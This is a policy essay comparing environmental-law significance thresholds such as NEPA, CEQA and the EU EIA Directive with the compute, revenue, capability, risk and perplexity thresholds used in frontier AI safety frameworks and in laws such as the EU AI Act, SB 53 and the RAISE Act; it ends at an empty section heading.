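# Setting Significance Thresholds That Trigger Obligations for Dangerous AI Capabilities

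## What a significance threshold is, in environmental law and in frontier AI

A significance threshold is the level of effect, capability or risk at which the law, or a company's own policy, imposes extra obligations, such as carrying out a study, adding a safeguard or halting the activity. Environmental law has used such thresholds since 1970 to decide which roads, dams and mines need a full study before construction. Since 2023, developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, have written their own thresholds for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and legislators have begun to refer to these thresholds.

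### Why laws use thresholds

A significance threshold turns a matter of degree, such as the amount of pollution or the danger from an AI model, into a yes-or-no legal duty, such as whether a company must file a report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule in which a regulator compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. For example, the Federal Reserve more closely supervises US banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

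A bank with $249 billion in assets is hardly safer than one with $251 billion. The rule treats them differently anyway, because the alternatives are to put the full duties on every bank or to decide each case individually. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect for this reason and because the quantity measured is usually a proxy. The rule uses a bank's assets, which an examiner can count, as a proxy for the harm that its failure would do.

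Environmental law often doesn't use a numerical threshold. Its central threshold is the word "significant", and an official has to judge whether a given project meets it. This makes the threshold harder to predict, but also makes it harder to keep a project just below it. Frontier AI developers also mostly define their thresholds in words, so they face many of the same disputes about what the words cover.

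### NEPA's three routes

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, binds US federal agencies rather than builders. It requires agencies to prepare a "detailed statement" for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment", as quoted in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). In that notice, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the act, confirmed the withdrawal of its own regulations, including those on how to judge significance. Federal actions include building, funding or permitting a project, so a private pipeline across federal land is covered because it needs a federal permit.

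Agencies handle most actions through categorical exclusions. An agency decides in advance that a whole class of actions normally has no significant effect, then approves actions in that class with little paperwork. The Bureau of Land Management, for example, has exclusions for snow fences and for nesting platforms for wild birds. Officials still have to check for extraordinary circumstances, which are features of a particular case that could make a normally harmless action harmful.

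Where no exclusion applies, the next step under the U.S. Code, as Congress amended it in 2023, depends on the effects the agency expects. If the agency foresees no significant effect, or does not know whether the effect will be significant, it writes an environmental assessment. This concise public document ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to prepare an environmental impact statement. The agency must issue an impact statement for any action with a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect", and it can skip the assessment if it sees such an effect from the outset. The statement sets out the effects, the harms that the agency cannot avoid, and the alternatives. A few actions require neither document, for instance where the agency has no legal power to take the environment into account.

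Nobody counts all of these decisions, so the usual government-wide figures are estimates that the Council on Environmental Quality bases on information from agencies. They appear in *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Two agencies could also give GAO their own totals for fiscal years 2008 to 2012.

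| Route | All agencies (estimate) | Department of Energy (9,060 analyses) | Forest Service (14,574 analyses) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Categorical exclusion | about 95% | 95% | 78% |
| Environmental assessment | under 5% | 2.6% | 20% |
| Environmental impact statement | under 1% | 2.4%, with supplement analyses | 2% |

The Forest Service, which manages land, wrote an assessment in about one case in five. Officials at both agencies told GAO that their reported shares of exclusions were probably too low, because their systems leave out some of the most routine cases. Agencies write few full statements. The Environmental Protection Agency counted 397 across the government in 2012, including both drafts and final versions. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) puts exclusions at over 95 percent, but that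 figure also comes from the Council, so it is not independent confirmation.

If the estimates are roughly right, the significance threshold mostly serves to let actions proceed quickly. For the great majority of actions, an agency decides significance once, when it defines the class, and then checks only for exceptions. An exclusion does not always mean that anyone has found the class harmless. The Congressional Research Service notes that when Congress writes an exclusion into a statute, no rule requires that the actions it covers normally lack significant effects.

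Much of this structure rested on regulations until the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 moved it into the statute, which then mentioned categorical exclusions by name for the first time. Agencies may now adopt one another's exclusions. To decide the level of review, they need new research only if it is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and timing are reasonable. Congress also limited environmental assessments to 75 pages and impact statements to 150, or 300 for extraordinarily complex actions, not counting appendices (Inside Energy & Environment, *Amendments to the National Environmental Policy Act*, 2023). Agencies have one year to complete an assessment and two years to complete an impact statement (Martin and Perls, *Decoding Agencies' New NEPA Procedures*, 2025). The median impact statement had been taking more than three years.

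Jones (2026), in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*, described the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act as a broad permitting package affecting reviews under NEPA and other statutes. President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). The act may have changed the 2023 wording, so it is worth checking before borrowing that wording.

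California and the European Union share the same basic idea of significance but apply it differently. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), also from 1970, covers state and local agencies, including a city council that approves a private housing scheme. Courts have long interpreted its trigger as a low bar. An agency must prepare a full report if substantial evidence supports a fair argument that the project may have a significant effect, even if there is also evidence to the contrary. The duty that follows is heavier than NEPA's. The agency must adopt feasible measures that would substantially lessen the significant effects, and it may accept the remaining effects only after explaining in writing why the project's benefits outweigh them. The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Directive, which dates from 1985, relies more on lists. One annex lists project types that always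 need an assessment, many defined by a numerical threshold, such as airports with a runway of 2,100 metres or more. Another lists types for which national authorities decide whether significant effects are likely, either case by case or by setting their own thresholds. Practitioners call this quick first check screening.

### The if-then idea in frontier AI

AI developers adopted thresholds to deal with a different problem from sorting a backlog of projects. Their models grew more capable with each generation, and there was no agreement about when a dangerous ability would appear. In September 2023, Anthropic responded with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of what people now call frontier safety frameworks. These are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within a year.

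These policies centre on conditional promises, or if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer that commits to adding stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if it finds that a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This requires the developer to choose which harms to plan for, describe the ability that would make each one more likely, and test new models for it. If-then commitments probably appeal partly because people who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does.

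The promised responses vary a good deal. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta would not release a model that reached its "High" level and would stop development at "Critical". Amazon would not deploy a model publicly until it had appropriate mitigations. Most frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, and a minority add harms such as unlawful discrimination at scale.

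At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries signed voluntary commitments to publish frameworks of this kind. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a framework.

Legislators have started to build on these documents. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024, and a code of practice followed in 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models comply. For the most advanced models, the code covers evaluation, risk mitigation, security and the reporting of serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them set their own capability thresholds. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it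 was too early to assess in detail how such laws would affect companies' practices or the risks.

The trigger can take several forms:

- A compute threshold applies once training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), such as the 10^25 in the EU AI Act.
- A capability threshold applies once a model has a described ability.
- A risk threshold applies at a stated probability and severity of harm.

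*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute only as an initial filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny, and uses capability and risk thresholds to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Bommasani and colleagues take a similar view of compute because the size of a training run reveals little about how people will distribute and use the model. Compute thresholds are therefore roughly equivalent to screening in environmental law, a simple early check that is not decisive by itself. Explicit risk thresholds remain rare. Bengio and colleagues found that frontier AI frameworks typically lack quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

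### Where the comparison breaks down

No published study appears to compare the two systems in full. The parallels here are therefore based on reading the primary texts together, and some are loose.

Under NEPA, a public agency makes the determination, which is the recorded decision on whether a project is above or below the threshold. A pipeline company may supply the analysis or pay a contractor for it, but GAO explains that the agency stays responsible for its scope and content. A frontier developer, by contrast, tests its own model and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold the developer set itself. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release, and only limited outside assessment of whether companies keep to their frameworks. Bommasani and colleagues cite as a warning an earlier AI rule in New York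 that let companies judge for themselves whether it covered them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which an outsider cannot tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law.

A highway agency that wants to build its highway also has a stake in finding no significant impact, which makes the contrast less sharp. The difference is that the agency has to give its reasons in a public document, and people who think the reasons are bad can take it to court.

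AI models also differ from the projects that environmental law assesses. A dam stays where it was built, whereas a model is a file that a thief can copy. Its developer can also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and after that nobody can recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues see fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard such open-weight models. Developers also keep getting more ability out of a finished model, through further training and more computing time per answer, so an assessment can go out of date even when the weights stay the same. Finally, an agency can study the river and review the dam before construction starts, but a developer can test a model only once it exists, when it can already be stolen.

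Some environmental reviews cover the effects of an entire federal programme rather than a single site. *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA) Amendments to NEPA*, the Council on Environmental Quality's summary of the 2023 changes, mentions these reviews as programmatic documents. This kind of review may be a closer match for a family of AI models than the review of a single project such as a dam.

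For a drafter, the most important difference is what crossing the threshold requires. NEPA requires an agency to study and disclose environmental effects, but not to choose the less harmful option. The Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that "NEPA itself does not mandate particular results". In *Administrative Bulkheads*, Tsuda quotes this passage but argues that disclosure still makes agencies more hesitant, because it gives opponents something to organise around, and that the administrative and political burdens can determine whether an action goes ahead.

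In frontier safety frameworks, developers promise safeguards, whereas NEPA requires only a study. An agency that does not know whether an effect is significant writes an assessment. In 2025, several AI developers could not rule out that further testing would show their new models to be over a threshold, so they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Wrongly finding an effect insignificant under NEPA deprives the public of a study, while wrongly finding a model below a framework's threshold can leave a dangerous model with ordinary protection.

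NEPA imposes a weaker duty than the frameworks do, but its duty is law. Much of the frameworks' duty is still a company's promise, which the company can rewrite. CEQA is closer to what the frameworks attempt because it legally requires feasible mitigation, and it is probably the better precedent for how safeguards should affect a finding of significance.

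## Choosing what to measure

Ideally, a drafter would attach duties to the harm a model will cause, but nobody can observe that harm in advance, so every threshold uses something a developer or regulator can find out sooner. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung) links the three main candidates, treating training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities and capabilities as a proxy for risk. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, but risk is what people care about. Some laws also use the size of the developer, which reveals little about any particular model.

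### Training compute

Compute captures the scale of the effort that goes into a model. For a language model that uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, the usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

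6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's threshold of 10^26. Training a model of this size on about 42 trillion tokens would reach California's threshold.

The developer chooses N and D, so it knows roughly where a model will fall relative to a compute threshold before it spends any money on training. An inspector can also easily check the compute a company reports. If the company used 16,000 chips that each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the run above would take about 65 days. A company that ran the chips for that long but reported much less compute would have to explain how it used them.

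Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N in the formula should count only the parameters used. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time needs only 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the same 15 trillion tokens, which puts it under the EU line despite its greater total size. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Generating the practice attempts takes computation too, so a legal definition has to specify whether that counts.

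A bigger problem is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that rules built on nested proxies can easily stop serving their purpose. It cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming at it. Developers also learn to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models over time. It can also catch models that took a great deal of compute but turned out mediocre or have no dangerous capabilities.

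### The lines now in law

The three main statutes all use compute, but they give it different legal effects.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute line | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Effect of crossing it | Presumption that the model poses systemic risk | The model is a "frontier model" | The model is a "frontier model" |
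| Company line for the heaviest duties | None | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, the legal test is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. An annex lists the factors the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users.

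SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, with no test of capability. A foundation model, meaning a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks, is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, including publishing basic information at release and reporting serious safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework.

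The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. When Governor Hochul signed the act that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that replaced this spending test with California's revenue threshold.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, shows how joining two measures with "or" rather than "and" changes which models a bill covers. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or models that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that scale. The performance test would have kept the bill from becoming too narrow as training methods improved. The final version, which Governor Newsom vetoed, dropped that test and covered only models that both exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100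 million to train.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the cost condition made no difference at the time, because any training run of 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. The condition would have mattered once chip time became cheaper. At $2 an hour for a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. At $1 an hour they cost about $69 million, and the bill would not have covered the same model, even though its capabilities were unchanged.

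### The developer's size or spending

Revenue is the easiest number to check because large companies' accountants and auditors already produce it. A company knows each January whether the law covers it for the year, whatever models it plans to train. Revenue mainly reflects whether a company can afford to comply. A $500 million threshold spares universities and small firms the expense of writing and maintaining a safety framework.

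Apart from affordability, another reason to regulate the company is that some dangers come from how a developer protects its models from theft or uses them internally before release. A duty on the whole organisation can cover those practices even if no particular model has met the threshold.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with billions in investment but no product could train a frontier model and stay below a revenue threshold, while a large retailer would exceed the threshold without having a frontier model. California avoids covering the retailer by applying its heavier duties only to companies with both a frontier model and high revenue, but this leaves the start-up with only the lighter duties. A threshold based on compute or research spending would cover the start-up, and spending seems to me the better measure of who is working at the frontier. However, it is harder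 to audit because a company has to decide which salaries and failed experiments to count.

Bommasani and colleagues also mention counting the people who use a model. User numbers indicate how far a harm could spread, but a regulator learns them only after release. They are also little help in identifying a model that one malicious customer could use to make a weapon.

### Tested capability

Testing what a model can do measures the danger much more directly than counting the operations used to train it. A cheap model and an expensive one get the same result if they have the same ability.

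The main drawback of testing capabilities directly is timing. A developer can forecast performance and test partly trained versions, but can get the full answer only once the model is finished. Testing also costs far more than calculating training compute. A serious test of weapons-related ability may need specialists to write the tasks and grade the answers, and perhaps a trial that compares novices who have the model with novices who do not. A regulator who wants to check the result needs access to the model and similar expertise.

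Tests can understate or overstate what a model can do. A model may fail because the testers prompted it badly or gave it poor tools, and a determined user may later do better. A model may also pass a test that leaves out the hardest practical steps of the real task. Even a perfect test would not settle how much harm to expect. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* attributes expected harm partly to factors outside the model, such as how many malicious people have access to it and how well society has prepared.

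### Estimated risk

Other industries set limits on the risk itself. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those two figures, many industries apply the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule, which requires the operator to reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

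*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues for doing something similar with AI. Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer to the harm society wants to avoid. They also measure different dangers in the same units. A company that writes one capability threshold for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons may accept far more expected harm from one than from the other without noticing. If it first decides how many expected deaths or dollars of damage are too many, it can set both thresholds to match. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the risk estimate, that the risk is acceptable. Because the limit applies to harm, it does not commit the company too early to a particular safeguard.

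The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks well. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 groups a year attempt an attack, that a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 to 3 percent, and that a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The model then adds 10 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 200 expected deaths a year. If the true number of groups could be anywhere from 1 to 100, the estimate ranges from 20 to 2,000, and the other two figures are open to question as well. A company that wants to release the model has a reason to prefer the lower end.

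Setting the limits also requires value judgements that better data would not settle, including how to weigh a model's benefits against its harms, how much the cost of safeguards should matter, and how cautious to be when the estimates are this uncertain. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung regard regulators as ultimately the most legitimate people to set the limits.

One proposal is to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first choose the level of harm it will not accept, then build a risk model that traces the steps from a capability to that harm. From this it would work out how capable an AI model could be before the risk became too high, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. For day-to-day decisions, the company would then test for the capability. It could also consult the risk estimate directly, but only as one consideration among several.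 Risk estimates could carry more weight if they became more reliable.

I find this persuasive, but when a company converts a risk estimate into a capability threshold, the estimate's uncertainty remains and becomes harder to see. The method is still better than choosing a capability that sounds alarming, provided the company publishes its risk model. Critics can then dispute the assumed number of attackers, which they couldn't do if the company had never written one down.

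*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found some support for this division of labour. Of the 379 experts invited, mostly from a network run by the OECD, 166 took part in autumn 2024 and rated their agreement with 98 statements. They generally agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. They also widely agreed that training compute should not be the only basis for judging a risk unacceptable.

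They disagreed about what compute should be used for instead. Some valued it as easy to measure and verify, while others thought developers could game it and that it would soon stop working. They also reached no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold. The survey is weaker evidence that experts want thresholds at all, because it included no direct question about that. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a long list of statements about how to design thresholds may have suggested that thresholds are desirable.

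### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. They average the negative logarithms of those probabilities to get the loss, L. Perplexity is e^L, and a lower value means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

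In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. He therefore wants developers to share their models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict text, and use it to inform common safety standards. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, developers would promise not to cross limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them. OpenAI's published scores fall from roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its latest models. Perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so these figures must be on a logarithmic scale.

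A week later, OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

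Some evidence suggests that loss tracks ability. Du and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes performed equally well on various tasks when they had the same loss. On certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a particular value. Drafters would like a threshold that models cross before this kind of jump. However, the researchers used the same training data, architecture and way of dividing text into tokens throughout, and rival companies differ in all three.

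Perplexity also improves on compute by reflecting gains in training efficiency. If a developer trains a better model with the same number of operations, the model's perplexity score falls while its operation count stays the same. But the score covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what reinforcement learning adds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit would have captured almost none of the progress that OpenAI made in that time through reasoning and other training after pretraining.

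Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised the same objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists them: loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number through their choice of training setup or test format, and a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The summary's figures illustrate the first drawback. On an index of overall capability, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 with a loss of about 0.902. GPT-4.5 scored only 137 with a lower loss of about 0.876, so a limit set between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

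*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, Ivanov fitted a line that predicts a model's score on a capability index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. That is about 52 percent of the pace, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. If the result holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov is unsure of, capping perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. I expect the real slowdown to be smaller, because developers facing a cap would move money and staff into whatever it did not cover.

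Developers could also manipulate the score. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability. The score can mislead even without manipulation, because confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković et al., 2026) shows that the more accurate of two models does not always have the better perplexity. A more confident model scores better only if its accuracy has risen enough to match its confidence.

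Perplexity could be a useful second measure for deciding which models need a closer look, particularly when a developer reports few operations but an unusually good score. It looks too narrow to use alone, and OpenAI proposes combining it with other measurements.

### When size is the only measure

Environmental law has already dealt with thresholds that rely on one convenient measure. In *WertInvest Hotelbetrieb*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in May 2023, a developer wanted to rebuild the site of the InterContinental hotel in Vienna's historic centre, a UNESCO World Heritage site, and add a tower. Austrian law required an environmental assessment for urban development projects only if they took up at least 15 hectares and had more than 150,000 square metres of floor space. This project covered about 1.5 hectares and had about 89,000 square metres of floor space,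 so it needed no assessment under Austrian law.

The Court held that the EIA Directive ruled out thresholds of this kind. Member states must set thresholds that take account of a project's nature and location as well as its size, because a small project in a sensitive place can have significant effects. The Court had told Ireland much the same in 1999. The Austrian thresholds were also so high that most projects in a built-up city, where space is scarce, would escape assessment in practice. The authorities therefore had to examine the individual project.

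A compute threshold can fail in the same two ways. It may be so high that it exempts nearly every model of some dangerous type, and it ignores the equivalent of location, such as a model's training data and who can get access to the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, addressed part of this problem. Its general threshold was 10^26 operations, but its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23, a thousand times lower. This is much like setting a lower threshold for building in a protected area.

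The comparison is limited because the Court was interpreting a directive that already required assessment wherever significant effects were likely, so the Austrian threshold conflicted with a higher rule. SB 53 has no such rule above it, so a Californian model trained with just under 10^26 operations is outside the law, however dangerous it is.

### Selecting with a number, deciding with a test

The sensible way to combine these measures is to keep compute, or another easily measured number, as the first filter and use a capability test to decide which models need stronger safeguards. OpenAI already does roughly this for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its scope from the definitions in California and EU law, then assesses the risks of the models within that scope.

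Using a number to select models for testing saves a lot of effort, but it can't catch more dangerous models than testing every model would. If 90 percent of dangerous models are above the threshold and the test detects 80 percent of those, the system catches 72 percent. A better test would still miss the 10 percent that are never tested. A drafter should therefore set the first threshold low and accept that most models above it will be harmless. This is practical only if crossing the threshold triggers something modest, such as a notification and a set of tests. When heavy duties follow automatically from the number, developers have good reason to lobby for a higher threshold, and the models just below it go unexamined.

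The rule also needs a way to cover dangerous models below the compute threshold. The EU lets the Commission designate models below 10^25 FLOP, which makes its design better to copy than California's, even for a drafter who prefers California's higher threshold. But the regulator has to learn about such a model in time, which is hard when the developer has no duty to report it. A second trigger that is easy to check would help, such as a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data or a duty to report an unexpectedly strong benchmark result. Meeting either trigger should be enough, since requiring both would let even more models through.

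## Wording the threshold

A capability test sorts models consistently only if everyone reads its threshold the same way, so that two assessors with the same results independently reach the same answer. US agencies and courts spent four decades trying to apply the word "significantly" consistently. AI developers now face much the same difficulty with their thresholds for weapons and hacking.

### The 1978 definition of "significantly"

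Congress did not define "significantly" in NEPA, so courts had to decide what it meant. In *Hanly v. Kleindienst* (1972), a dispute over a federal jail in Manhattan, the appeals court considered how far the effects exceeded those of existing uses nearby and how large they were in absolute terms. The Council on Environmental Quality had issued guidelines, but some agencies and courts treated them as only advisory, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *New Rules for the NEPA Process* (1979). The council replaced them with binding rules in *National Environmental Policy Act-Regulations* (1978), which it hoped would reduce paperwork and delay and lead to better decisions.

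Under the definition as it stood in Code of Federal Regulations' *Significantly* (2015), officials had to consider both context and intensity. Context is the setting of the project. For a project at one site, officials usually looked at effects in the locality rather than the world, so filling a pond could be significant in a desert town but trivial in Minnesota. Intensity is the severity of the effect, and the council listed ten factors for judging it. Officials used the same text for very different decisions. For example, CFSAN (2006), the US food regulator's centre for food safety, reproduced it for work on food additives.

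| Intensity factor | What an official had to find out |
| --- | --- |
| Benefits and harms | Is there a significant effect, even if it is good on balance? |
| Health and safety | How far does the action affect the public's health or safety? |
| Unique area | Are there parks, wetlands, prime farmland or historic sites nearby? |
| Controversy | Are the effects likely to be highly controversial? |
| Uncertainty | Are the effects highly uncertain, or the risks unknown? |
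| Precedent | Does the action commit the agency in principle to later, significant ones? |
| Accumulation | Do small effects add up with those of related actions? |
| Historic and scientific resources | Would the action harm listed sites or destroy important resources? |
| Protected species | Would it harm an endangered species or its critical habitat? |
| Other law | Does it threaten to break an environmental law? |

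Factors that referred to a list kept by someone else worked best. With the endangered species list, for example, both sides in a lawsuit could agree on whether a species was listed. They could still argue about the degree of harm, and courts held that harm to a few animals was not necessarily significant harm to the species.

"Highly controversial" was much looser, because read literally it would cover any project that neighbours opposed. Courts made it workable by requiring a substantial dispute about the size, nature or effect of the action, not just opposition to it. In *National Parks Conservation Association v. Semonite* (2019), the Army Corps of Engineers had approved a power line across the James River near historic Jamestown. Other government bodies with expertise in historic places had repeatedly criticised the Corps's analysis, and the D.C. Circuit ordered a full impact statement.

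Courts also gave the uncertainty factor some weight. When the National Park Service let more cruise ships into Glacier Bay, its assessment described some effects on wildlife as unknown. The Ninth Circuit held in 2001 that the agency had to study those effects first, because more research could reduce the uncertainty. The precedent factor rarely decided a case, because approving one project seldom binds an agency to approve the next.

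The council gave the factors no weights. The Ninth Circuit held in *Ocean Advocates v. Army Corps of Engineers* (2005) that one factor may be enough in appropriate circumstances. That helps challengers, but assessors still have to judge when those circumstances exist. Two officials could agree on all ten factors and still disagree about whether a project's effects are significant. Still, the list made an agency's reasoning easier to check, because an assessment that left out a nearby wetland had an obvious gap.

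The council dropped the ten factors in 2020. The Council on Environmental Quality's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions Phase 2* (2024) restored context and intensity, with eight factors, none of which covered controversy. The council later withdrew its regulations, including that version.

### Putting a number on greenhouse gases

Greenhouse gases fit the 1978 definition badly. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a project's location doesn't help determine whether its emissions are significant, and any single project's share of global warming is tiny. A numerical threshold looked like the obvious solution.

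In February 2022 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate gas pipelines in the United States, adopted an interim policy with a threshold of 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The commission would presume that a project emitting at least that much had a significant effect, but anyone could offer evidence to rebut the presumption. It estimated that the threshold would cover about 99 percent of the emissions from its gas projects.

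Even this threshold depended on its wording. The commission intended to count emissions from customers burning the gas, where these were reasonably foreseeable, and to assume by default that the pipeline ran full. Burning a million cubic feet of gas releases roughly 55 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a pipeline reaches 100,000 tonnes by carrying about 5 million cubic feet a day:

100,000 ÷ (55 × 365) ≈ 5.

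Large interstate pipelines carry more than a billion. If the commission had counted only construction and the pipeline's own equipment, the same threshold would have exempted many of these projects.

The policy lasted five weeks. In March 2022, after objections from the industry and in Congress, the commission turned it into a draft and stopped applying it. For most of the next three years it published projects' emissions while declining to call them significant or insignificant, and in January 2025 it closed the proceeding without adopting a threshold. The commission had long maintained that no accepted method links one project's emissions to specific physical effects on the environment. Without such a link, it was hard to defend a threshold of 100,000 over one of 25,000 or a million.

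California has kept numeric thresholds for longer, partly because agencies must support any threshold they adopt for general use under CEQA with substantial evidence. They must also adopt it through a public process. In 2010 the San Francisco Bay Area's air district set a threshold of 1,100 tonnes a year for housing and commercial projects. The district had calculated how far new development would have to cut emissions for the region to do its part towards the state's 2020 target. It estimated that the threshold would cover about 59 percent of projects and 92 percent of all project emissions. The air district for greater Los Angeles used 10,000 tonnes for industrial projects.

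California's courts have enforced the evidence requirement. The developers of Newhall Ranch, a planned community north of Los Angeles, argued that their emissions were insignificant because they would be 31 percent below business as usual, while the state as a whole needed a cut of only 29 percent. The California Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2015 because nothing in the record showed that a statewide average was the right standard for a single new development. In 2018 an appeals court struck down San Diego County's threshold of 4.9 tonnes per resident and worker, because the county had relied on statewide data without showing that they fitted local projects, and had skipped the public process.

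In 2022, the Bay Area district dropped its 1,100-tonne threshold for buildings. It now asks whether a project leaves out natural gas, provides for electric cars and limits driving, or instead complies with a local climate plan. Assessors can check most of this against the project's plans without forecasting emissions. A drafter who cannot defend a number may still be able to write a precise threshold by naming features that anyone can observe.

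### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

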